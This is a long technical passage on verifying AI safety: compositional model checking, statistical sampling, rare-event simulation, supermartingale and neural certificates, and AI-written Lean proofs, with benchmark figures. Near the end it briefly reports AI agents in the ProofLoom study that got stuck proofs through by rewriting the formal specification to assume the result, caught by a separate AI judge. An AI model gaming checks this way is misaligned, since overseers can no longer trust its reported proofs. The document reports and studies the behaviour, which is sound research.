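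Two-way doors also create loops, which can magnify errors. Suppose each visit to a room leads to the goal with a probability between 0.001 and 0.009, and back to the previous room with probability 0.99, from which the robot always returns. The bounds for one visit are only 0.008 apart, but the total probability of reaching the goal lies between 0.001 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.1 and 0.009 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.9.

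The 2024 method with caching works backwards from the goal, so it solves each room only for the combinations of chances that occur behind its doors, and it stores the results for reuse. Watanabe and colleagues tested three versions. The one that reuses a result only for exactly the same combination solved the two-way grid of small rooms in 32 seconds, while checking the whole model took 15 seconds on the same computer. The two that also reuse results for similar combinations did not finish within 900 seconds. On the large one-way grid, however, one of these two was the only version to finish. It took 273 seconds, including 226 to prove that the answer was accurate enough. Any answer the method gives is sound, but nobody has proved that it always finishes. Someone also has to divide the model into parts, and the problem of finding a good division of an existing model is still unsolved.

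A later paper, *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (van der Vegt, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025), addresses the simpler question of whether a policy can ensure, with probability 1, that something keeps happening forever, such as a robot returning to its charger. Answering it requires knowing which sets of exits a policy can lead to, but not the probabilities. A part with 20 exits can have about a million such sets, but van der Vegt and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm that avoids listing them all.

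The number of exits could be a serious problem for a world model. An exit is a state in which the system leaves a part, so a door counts as one exit only if nothing else about the room matters afterwards. Suppose a household robot leaves a kitchen with one door and five dangerous objects, each in one of 20 places. If the robot or a child might come back, the objects' positions still matter, and the door counts as 20⁵ = 3.2 million exits.

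### Parts that run at the same time

String diagrams of MDPs do not cover parts that run in parallel, such as several cars on a road. Watanabe and colleagues expected that covering them would require much more information about each part. The usual approach to parallel parts is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which a checker verifies one part on the assumption that the rest of the system behaves in a certain way, and separately verifies that assumption.

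Kwiatkowska, Norman, Parker and Qu published a rule of this kind for probabilistic systems in 2010. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, illustrate it with a controller that shuts down a machine when it detects a problem. The controller should send a warning first, but with probability 0.2 it fails to send one. Without a warning, the machine has a 10% chance of failing to shut down correctly. The goal is to prove that it shuts down correctly with probability at least 0.98:

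1. The checker looks at the controller alone and confirms that it sends a warning before the shutdown command with probability at least 0.8.
2. It then looks at the machine alone. It considers every possible way of sending commands that includes a warning with probability at least 0.8, and confirms that none of them makes the machine fail with probability above 0.02.
3. The rule allows it to conclude that the two together succeed with probability at least 0.98.

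The checker never builds the combined model. The second step is harder than an ordinary check because it involves two probabilities at once, one for the warning and one for the failure. The checker solves it with linear programming, where each unknown is the expected number of times the system makes a particular choice in a particular state.

Forejt and colleagues report results for Aspnes and Herlihy's consensus protocol, in which computers agree on a value using the shared coin described earlier. Each round of the protocol has its own coin. The checker verified the coins separately, then used the results as an assumption about the coins when it checked the computers.

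| Computers | States in the whole model | Checked whole | Checked in parts | Unknowns | Maximum probability of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 166,614 | 343 s | 7.8 s | 2,372 | 0.000156 |
| 3 | 1,418,545 | 18,971 s | 29.6 s | 40,542 | 0.229092 |
| 3 | 150,487,585 | 78,955 s | 376.1 s | 141,168 | 0.052483 |
| 3 | 1,053,762,385 | Out of memory | 396.3 s | 141,168 | 0.001734 |
| 3 | 2,028,200,209 | Out of memory | 471.9 s | 141,168 | 0.000623 |

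Checking in parts was about 640 times as fast as checking the whole model in the second row, and about 210 times as fast in the third. The two methods gave the same probability in every case where both finished.

In the last three rows, the whole model grows because the coin's counter has a longer range. The number of unknowns stays the same, because the coin affects the computers only through whether it showed them all the same side. But the computers are still checked together as one part, because they keep reading each other's values. With four rounds, going from two computers to three multiplied the number of unknowns by 60, from 2,372 to 141,168. If each further computer had the same effect, there would be about 500 million unknowns with five computers.

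### Finding a small assumption

In the shutdown example, an assumption that warnings arrive with probability 0.9 would be false. Assuming 0.7, the checker could prove only that the machine shuts down correctly with probability 0.97. A checker can calculate the best probability to assume automatically, but it is harder to find the right event to make an assumption about, in this case "the warning comes before the shutdown command".

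Engineers who know the system often have a good idea of what to assume. Researchers have also automated the search for assumptions with L*, an algorithm that learns small automata from examples. L* generates an assumption and the checker tests it. If the test fails, L* uses the counterexample to revise the assumption. The method in *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Systems* (2012) instead starts with a coarse abstraction of one part and adds detail until the proof succeeds. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) and *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) extend compositional reasoning to parts whose probabilities are unknown or uncertain.

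These methods can't find a small assumption if none exists. Forejt and colleagues expect large savings only when the automaton for the assumption is much smaller than the part it replaces. Suppose one part is a queue that holds up to 20 yes-or-no messages, and the other part is safe only if messages come out in the order they went in. An automaton that checks the order has to store every message still in the queue. It therefore needs as many states as the queue, one for each of the 2,097,151 possible contents, so the checker saves nothing. Queues like this also stopped the spacecraft checks at 26 to 37 machines.

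### Common causes

Going from three rounds to four in the consensus protocol squares the probability of error. With the longest counter, for example, the probability falls from 0.024960 to 0.000623. The bounds for separate rounds can be multiplied because each round uses new coin flips, and the bound for one round holds whatever happened in the others.

In most systems, failures can share causes. Suppose two safety devices each fail with probability 0.001. They fail together with probability 10⁻⁶ only if their failures are independent. The table shows what happens if some of each device's failures come from a single event, such as a power cut, that disables all the devices at once.

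| Share of each device's failures due to the common cause | Two devices both fail | Three devices all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 |
| 1% | 0.000011 | 0.000010 |
| 10% | 0.000101 | 0.000100 |
| All | 0.001 | 0.001 |

If only one failure in a hundred comes from the common cause, the probability that both devices fail together is eleven times the product of their individual failure probabilities. Adding a third device reduces the risk of them all failing together a thousandfold if all failures are independent, but only by about 9% in the second row.

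A common cause can make joint failure much more likely without disabling every component. Suppose a car's camera and laser scanner each miss an obstacle with probability 0.001 on average, but 0.09 in fog, which is present 1% of the time. Even if their errors are independent in any given weather, both miss the obstacle with probability 0.000081, which is 81 times the product of their average probabilities.

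A model checker does not detect such a connection by itself. When two parts of a model make a random move at the same moment, the standard way of combining them multiplies their probabilities. If the model leaves out the fog, the checker computes one in a million, which is correct for the model but not for the real sensors. The designer can fix this by adding the fog as a third part that affects both sensors. But every assumption about the sensors then has to treat foggy and clear weather separately, and ten such yes-or-no causes would create up to 1,024 cases.

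Without information about common causes, a sound bound on the probability that both devices fail is 0.001, the same as for one device. The probability that at least one part fails is easier to bound, because it is never more than the sum of the parts' separate failure probabilities. If a system needs all of its 10,000 parts to work, and each part fails with probability at most 10⁻⁷, the system fails with probability at most 0.001.

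### Contracts and world models built from parts

Some researchers want to apply assume-guarantee reasoning to AI systems through contracts, which state what a component may assume about its surroundings and what it must then guarantee. Sanjit Seshia, who co-wrote Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, and others have long argued for this approach. It is hard to define what a neural network should recognise as a pedestrian, so they suggest starting from a requirement for the whole car, such as keeping a safe distance, and working out what the camera system must guarantee for the car to meet it. For example, the contract could require the camera system to detect anything within 30 metres with a specified probability. The designers would still have to prove that it does, or estimate the probability from tests.

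Dalrymple said the hardest piece of his plan was a framework for building world models out of parts. In *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling* (2023), he and Lynch proposed using category theory to create tools for understanding systems on a global scale. One problem they wanted to solve was that such models draw on several sciences, each with its own mathematics and software. ARIA later funded a team led by David Jaz Myers, which included Lynch, to develop such a framework. According to ARIA, the aim was to let experts and computers jointly design a model of an AI system's surroundings that people can inspect, and later to add formal verification of safety.

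Many other teams were designing mathematical frameworks, and Myers was supposed to combine them all. *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* reports that Dalrymple then removed all but a few of these teams from the main project. He kept Myers's theory, the double operadic theory of systems, and a project to build software for programming with ideas from category theory. *safeguarded ai meeting* (2025), by a mathematician who helps build epidemic models, traces part of the inspiration for Myers's theory to the mathematics behind those models.

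The most visible product so far is CatColab, a platform for building models collaboratively. *ACT for modeling* describes it as based on category theory but intended for scientists in general, and says that its developers are adding ideas from Myers's theory. In February 2026, *0001 Set-theoretic models of double theories* (Patterson, 2026) pointed out that the platform's existing design did not suit many quantitative models, including systems of differential equations, and proposed a way to support them. A funding proposal on Manifund, *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI*, is closer to model checking. It describes plans for a probabilistic model checker for Petri nets, a kind of model that users can assemble from parts, with self-driving cars and power grids among the possible applications.

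These tools mainly help people write and combine models, which does not make the models easier to verify. A short PRISM program can describe a model far too large to check. A framework reduces the work of verification only if it also specifies how to combine the guarantees for the parts, as string diagrams do for parts that run in sequence. None of these projects had reported a safety probability for a large world model by late 2026.

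### Whether the parts of the world are loosely coupled

Compositional verification works best when each part affects the others in only a few, simple ways. We can expect this in many situations, because physical effects are mostly local and anything more than a few hundred metres away rarely affects a car, for example. Engineers also deliberately design systems with simple interfaces. On the European Space Agency's satellite, checking a battery fault on the power subsystem alone took minutes instead of days.

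Checking the parts separately could make the models much smaller. In the crude version of the road scene, each road user has 6,400 possible states, so ten together have 10³⁸. But a collision involves the AI's car and one other road user. If a contract guarantees that the car always brakes for anything in its path, a checker could examine the car with each of the nine others in turn. Each of these nine models would have 41 million states, or about 3 GB, and adding the nine risks would give a sound bound on the risk of any collision.

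This stops working if the car may also swerve. A car that swerves to avoid a cyclist might hit a pedestrian, and a model containing only the car and the pedestrian can't show when it will swerve. If the model lets the car swerve at any time, the bound will probably be useless. Adding the cyclist increases the model to 262 billion states, which would take 20 TB. In the finer version of the scene, even a model with two road users would take about 49 TB.

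Couplings that seem negligible can be too strong to leave out. The error limit calculated earlier for a task of a million steps was 10⁻⁹ per step, and leaving out an interaction that matters once in a million steps would exceed it a thousandfold. Common causes of failure also matter more as the target probability falls, because independent failures become rarer while a power cut stays as likely as before.

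An AI system can connect parts of the world that were separate. A household robot can carry a knife from the kitchen to a child's bedroom, and a contract about the bedroom would have to rule this out. If a million patients use the same AI medical adviser, an error in its neural network could harm all of them at once, whereas a million doctors would rarely make the same mistake at the same time. The risk to each patient might be the same either way, so contracts that cover patients one by one would not reveal the difference.

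Designers can sometimes enforce loose coupling. A fence around a factory robot keeps people out of its reach, and separate power supplies remove one common cause of failure. A contract for the robot can rely on these barriers, as long as the model includes the chance that they fail. Few such barriers exist on a public road or in a home, so the designer would need evidence that the parts affect each other as little as the contracts assume.

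## Sampling and proof certificates: bounds without listing the states

Abstraction and compositional verification shorten the list of states a checker has to go through, but sampling and proof certificates don't need a list at all. A sampling tool runs the model many times and counts the failures. A certificate is usually a formula or neural network that assigns a number to every state, and it proves a bound if those numbers satisfy a few conditions.

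These methods give guarantees of different strengths. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers as follows:

| Level | Verifier |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 to 3 | Tests, from improvised ones to standard ones with random variations |
| 4 and 5 | Automated search for inputs that cause failures; at level 5 the search also uses the AI's internal states |
| 6 and 7 | Methods that would cover every possible input if they ran forever |
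| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a limited time |
| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Sampling comes closest to level 8, because a formula bounds the error after a given number of runs. It falls short of level 9 because an unlucky sample can produce a bound below the true probability. A certificate reaches level 9, and a short one can reach level 10. Dalrymple and colleagues write that people don't have to read a formal proof if they trust the program that checks it, which may be only a few hundred lines long.

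### Statistical model checking

If a tool simulates the corridor robot many times and the robot always strides, the robot falls in about 14.5% of the runs. Estimating a probability this way is called statistical model checking. The tool only has to store the current state of each run as it simulates it, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of states.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, derive the number of runs from a theorem that Okamoto proved in 1959. The average of k runs exceeds the true probability by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2kε²). The same limit applies to an average that is too low, so the total probability of an error of at least ε is at most 2e^(−2kε²). For this to be at most δ, the tool needs

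k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, which gives 3.689 / 0.0002, or about 18,450 runs. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so a road scene with 10⁵⁹ states needs as many runs as the four-state corridor, although each run takes longer.

An error of 0.01 is far too large if the acceptable failure rate is one in a billion. Reducing the error to 10⁻⁹ would take 1.8 × 10¹⁸ runs under the formula. But if no run fails, about 3 billion runs are enough to rule out a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ or more with 95% confidence, as in the earlier calculation for a world model's error per step. If the true failure rate were 10⁻⁹, the probability of that many runs without a failure would be (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(3,000,000,000), or about 0.05. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% takes only 4.6 times as many runs.

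Whether 3 billion runs are feasible depends on the simulator. At 1,000 runs per second, they take 35 days on one processor, or less than an hour on 1,000 processors. If the world model is instead the 10-billion-parameter network from the earlier estimate, and each run has 1,000 steps, they take almost two years on a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. A large company with many such machines could do this, but it would be expensive. If each run were an hour of driving on real roads, the test would take about 340,000 years of driving.

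The system also has to be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. With a true failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the limit, it would still have a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 billion runs.

Many sampling tools give weaker guarantees than they state. Budde and colleagues found that several use textbook formulas whose confidence intervals, for some probabilities, contain the true value less often than stated. After 100 runs without a failure, the simplest of these, the Wald interval, gives an upper limit of 0 on the probability of failure, while the Clopper–Pearson interval, which they recommend, gives 3.6%. Another mistake is to check the interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough, since it may be narrow only by luck. Confidence sequences are intervals that stay valid whenever the tool stops, and *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of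 Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies them to MDPs.

Questions without a time limit cause a further problem, because a run that hasn't failed yet might still fail later. The tool therefore has to detect when failure has become impossible. In general, it can do this only by storing the states it has visited, so its memory use can again grow with the model. Most standard models avoid the problem because their runs end in a single final state, such as the corridor's exit.

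### Rare events

Specialised simulators can estimate very small probabilities with far fewer runs. Importance sampling, for example, makes failures more likely in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose two devices fail independently with probability 0.001 each. The simulator gives each a failure probability of 0.5, so both fail in a quarter of the runs. It then counts each double failure as 0.001² / 0.5² = 0.000004 of one, which gives the correct average of one in a million.

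Another technique, importance splitting, copies runs that come close to failure. If a queue overflows at 30 customers, the tool can copy each run several times when it reaches 10 customers and again at 20, and continue each copy separately. It then multiplies the estimated probabilities of getting from each level to the next.

In the rare-event category of QComp 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues let each tool run for up to 30 minutes. The table shows some of the final estimates.

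| Event | Reference value | Tool | Estimate with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A queue overflows before it empties | 9.23 × 10⁻¹⁰ | DFTRES | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ ± 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| The same queue overflows within 565 time units | 9.00 × 10⁻⁸ | DFTRES | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ ± 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| The same queue overflows within 565 time units | 9.00 × 10⁻⁸ | modes | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ ± 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| The last of seven queues holds at least 30 customers | about 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | modes | 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ ± 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

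Plain simulation would need about 130 trillion independent observations, on average, to see the event in the last row once. The simulator modes produced an estimate of 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ after only one minute.

In the second row, DFTRES, which uses importance sampling, gave an estimate about seven times too low, and its interval excluded the true value by a wide margin. Its estimates after 1, 5 and 10 minutes were eight to ten times too low. Yet it was extremely precise on the first question, which was about the same queue. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, its method works best when a few unlikely steps lead to the event. If a simulator rarely samples an important route to failure, its interval can be narrow and wrong, with no sign of the error in the output.

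Most of the good results on queues also needed settings tailored to the model. When a tool's default and tailored settings gave clearly different answers, the organisers reported the one closer to the known value. A safety engineer who doesn't know the true probability can't choose between the answers this way.

### Choices without probabilities

A more basic limitation of sampling for guaranteed-safe AI is that a simulator cannot sample a choice that has no assigned probability. It has to replace the passer-by in the corridor with, for example, a fair coin flip each time the robot is on the second square. The risk of falling is then 16%, and the user can estimate it as precisely as they like by running enough simulations. But a passer-by who always makes the robot creep raises the risk to 24%. If the limit were 20%, the robot would pass the simulated test even though its risk can exceed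 the limit.

Sampling every way of choosing is impossible for all but the smallest models. With two options in each of 300 states, there are 2³⁰⁰ fixed ways to choose, not counting choices that depend on the past. A tool can instead use its runs to estimate the probabilities of individual transitions and then compute the worst case. Budde and colleagues point out that this takes memory quadratic in the number of states, which loses the main advantage of sampling.

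Sampling works well if the designer has fixed the AI's policy and assigned probabilities to everyone else's behaviour. It works even with a learned simulator whose states nobody can list. It doesn't give a worst-case guarantee for a model that doesn't assign probabilities to people's behaviour.

Partial exploration combines sampling with ordinary model checking. A tool uses simulated runs or a similar search to find the states a system is likely to visit, and builds only those. It gets an upper bound on the probability of failure by counting unexplored states as failures, and a lower bound by counting them as successes. Suppose a machine has 300 components, and each fails during a mission with probability 0.0001, independently of the others. There are 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of working and broken components, but the 4.5 million with at most three failures account for all but about 3 × 10⁻⁸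 of the probability. Partial exploration works much less well when the probability is spread over too many states, as in a busy road scene, or when an adversary can steer the system into unlikely states. In QComp 2023, the partial-exploration tool Ragtimer almost matched the true probability of 3.06 × 10⁻⁷ for one chemical reaction. For another, its lower bound was 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ when the true value was 1.7 × 10⁻⁷.

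### How a function can prove a bound

Suppose a robot is x steps away from the edge of a roof that extends without limit in the other direction. In each time step, it moves one step away from the edge with probability 2/3 and one step closer with probability 1/3. It falls if x reaches 0. The model has infinitely many states, so no tool can list them. But the function V(x) = (1/2)ˣ proves a bound on the risk:

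1. V is never negative, and it equals 1 when the robot falls.
2. After one step, the average value is 2/3 × V(x + 1) + 1/3 × V(x − 1). Since V(x + 1) is half of V(x) and V(x − 1) is twice V(x), this equals 1/3 × V(x) + 2/3 × V(x) = V(x). So V doesn't increase on average.
3. At any later time, the average of V over all possible runs is therefore at most its starting value. Runs that have ended in a fall contribute 1 to this average, and no run contributes less than 0. So the probability of having fallen can't exceed the starting value.

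A robot that starts 20 steps from the edge falls with probability at most (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million, however long it keeps moving. A quantity that never increases on average is a supermartingale, so V is called a supermartingale certificate.

Certificates also handle nondeterminism, unlike plain sampling. Suppose a passer-by can change how slippery the roof is at every step, but can't raise the probability of moving closer to the edge above 1/3. If the probability is 0.3, the average value of V after one step is (0.7 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 2) V(x) = 0.95 V(x). The bound holds whatever the passer-by does, because no available choice increases V on average.

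With 300 such robots on the roof, each able to be in at least 100 places, the model has at least 10⁶⁰⁰ states, far more than the household or the road scene. The sum of the robots' 300 functions is a new certificate, which is at least 1 as soon as any robot falls. If they all start 20 steps from the edge, the probability that any of them ever falls is at most 300 × (1/2)²⁰, or about 0.0003. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states, and it holds even if the robots get in each other's way, as long as this never raises any robot's probability of moving closer to the edge above 1/3.

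The linear program for the corridor uses the same conditions, so any numbers that satisfy its constraints are a certificate. For example, a risk of 0.3 from the first square and 0.25 from the second would work, but these give a looser bound than 0.24 and 0.2. A certificate saves space when a short formula can supply these numbers instead of a tool storing one for each state.

### Certificates that neural networks learn

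For a pendulum or an aircraft, a suitable formula is much harder to guess. Researchers have long searched among polynomials. *StochasticBarrier.jl* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) presents software that finds polynomials or functions with a constant value in each region. The software is up to 10,000 times as fast as its closest competitor. Other researchers train a neural network to be the certificate, since networks can represent many more functions.

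In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train a certificate network and a policy network together, alternating training with verification. The verifier uses a grid of cells, as for an interval MDP, and tests the certificate's conditions at the centre of each cell. To cover the rest of the cell, it requires a safety margin based on how steeply the networks can rise or fall. If a condition fails, the verifier shrinks the cell or returns the failure as a training example.

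A steep certificate therefore needs small cells, and the certificate has to be steep to prove a strong guarantee. Proving a success probability of 99.9999%, for example, requires a certificate that rises from at most 1 at the start to at least a million in the unsafe region. Badings and colleagues instead train the network to represent the certificate's logarithm, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8.

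*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) builds the check into training, so the certificate is valid as soon as the training error reaches zero. In both papers, success means reaching a goal without first entering an unsafe region.

| Source | System | Dimensions | Guaranteed success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badings and colleagues | Four control problems | 2 | 99.9999% | Under 3 minutes on average |
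| Badings and colleagues | Triple integrator (a standard test system) | 3 | 99.9999% | 8 minutes |
| Badings and colleagues | Robot moving on a plane | 3 | 99.99% | 7 minutes |
| Badings and colleagues | Preliminary test | 4 | 99.99%, in 5 of 10 attempts | Up to 90 minutes |
| Kong and colleagues | Tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | 95% | 23 hours |
| Kong and colleagues | Geometric Brownian motion | 4 | 95% | 71 minutes |
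| Kong and colleagues | Geometric Brownian motion | 5 | 95% | 32 hours |

(Geometric Brownian motion is a standard random process whose fluctuations grow with its size.)

The bounds of one in a million are far better than those the interval MDPs achieved in Gracia and Lahijanian's experiments, although the systems differ. But the number of dimensions is hardly larger. When Kong and colleagues went from four dimensions to five, the number of cells they needed rose from 61,228 to 342,208, and the time rose by a factor of 27. If each further dimension also multiplied the time by 27, six dimensions would take five weeks and seven would take more than two and a half years, while the earlier estimate with ten road users has 40 dimensions.

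The networks are small too. Those of Badings and colleagues have three hidden layers of 128 neurons, or roughly 34,000 parameters each.

For ten dimensions, Kong and colleagues switched to sampling and tested the certificate's conditions at a million random points, which took a minute and a half. This shows, with extremely high confidence, that the conditions hold everywhere except in at most 0.013% of the space. In ten dimensions, a region of that size could still be a box that spans 41% of the range of every variable, since 0.41¹⁰ is about 0.00013. If the conditions fail there, the bound on the risk may be wrong.

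Checking a certificate is supposed to be easier than finding it, but with neural networks the check is often the bottleneck. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that most methods rely on solvers whose running time can grow exponentially with the network's size. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write that the best solvers for systems with neural controllers can't yet handle the networks and physics of real autonomous machines. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) makes some progress by including the check in training, with computation that grows only polynomially, and reports particularly good results on high-dimensional systems.

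Reinforcement learning might supply certificates with little extra work. While training a policy, it often also learns a value function, which predicts future reward from each state. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that, with a suitable reward, a policy's value function can be turned into a certificate if the policy meets its specification with probability 1. Their experiments used only a small grid world, and a value function learned by a large network would still need checking.

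### AI systems that search for proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that proving even simple properties of software took a great deal of expert work, and hoped that AI could take over much of it. Proof search has become far stronger since then. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 came with a proof that the proof checker Lean had verified, so an AI system can settle a famous question without anyone having to take the result on trust.

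AI has also made rapid progress on proofs about software. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan and Kan (2026) gave a general-purpose coding agent the 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a logic for verifying programs that run in parallel. The agent proved all of them without help from an expert. It also proved all 217 lemmas about parts of Rust's standard library. Experts had already proved the Iris lemmas, so the agent didn't have to work out which statements were true and useful.

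Finding a safety certificate requires inventing the function as well as proving that it works. *BarrierBench* (2025) tested whether language models could propose such functions for a solver to check. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, added Lean for cases the solvers can't settle. In one of their examples, the language model has to keep a system with two variables, x₁ and x₂, out of an unsafe region:

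1. The language model proposes a controller and the function 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside a circle and negative outside it. The system starts inside, and the unsafe region lies outside.
2. The framework turns the proposal into four conditions. One of them is that the system always moves inwards when it reaches the circle.
3. Solvers prove three conditions but run out of time on this one, which contains a cosine.
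4. An AI agent writes a Lean proof of the remaining condition. Lean rejects its first two attempts and accepts the third.

The framework found and verified certificates for 81 of 105 systems within 40 minutes each. On the 51 systems that at least one of five earlier tools could handle, it succeeded on 40, while the earlier tools together succeeded on 19. Only 11 of those 19 certificates passed when Cao and colleagues enforced the exact conditions. But none of the 105 systems involves chance. The certificates prove that a system can't fail, and such a proof is impossible for most of the world models in guaranteed-safe AI.

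AI systems can also write long proofs about random processes. In *ProofLoom*, Wang, Li and Yuan (2026) used AI agents to formalise 33 stochastic optimisation algorithms, such as those that train neural networks on random samples of data. The agents produced 490,693 lines of Lean code with no gaps in the proofs. They also found 28 errors, gaps and mismatches in the published sources, including a textbook result that has a counterexample. Such theorems typically hold for any number of parameters, so the proofs don't get longer as the algorithm's state grows. However, the theorems are about whether the algorithms converge, and the agents were working from arguments that people had already written out.

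No AI-written proof in this work bounds the probability that an AI causes harm in a detailed model of a road or a home. But proof search improved so much in 2026 that the lack of such a proof is weak evidence of what AI could prove if it had a suitable world model.

### What a stronger search can't supply

Every finite MDP has a certificate, because the exact maximum risk from each state satisfies all the conditions. But this certificate may have no description much shorter than the list of states. If every true bound had a proof whose length and checking time were polynomial in the length of the program that describes the MDP, then NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, would equal EXPTIME. Most theorists think the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, some safe models have no short proof that they are safe.

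A short proof can also exist outside the family of functions that a tool searches. Cao and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Liu and Fitzsimmons, who found a stable two-variable system that no polynomial certificate can prove stable. An AI that can try other kinds of functions has an advantage here. But if it finds no proof, the designer doesn't know whether the system is unsafe, the proof is too long, or the search was too brief.

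Designers can make a system easier to prove safe. A car that always keeps its stopping distance needs a much simpler proof than one that weaves through traffic. Kong and colleagues trained the tilt-rotor aircraft's controller and its certificate together for this reason. The resulting AI may be slower or less capable.

A stronger prover also can't guarantee that the world model is right. Wang and colleagues ran into a mild form of this problem. When a proof got stuck, their agents could revise the formal description of the algorithm, and some revisions made the proof possible by assuming what it was supposed to show. The researchers added a separate AI judge to reject such changes. In a test on 43 stuck proofs, removing the judge raised the number of incorrect repairs from one to six. Their agents could at least compare each revision with a published algorithm, whereas the designer of a household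 model would have to compare it with the household itself.

If the robot on the roof really moves closer to the edge with probability 0.4 instead of 1/3, its risk of ever falling from 20 steps away is (2/3)²⁰, or about 1 in 3,300, which is 315 times the proven bound. Lean would still accept the proof, because it is correct for the model, where the probability is 1/3.
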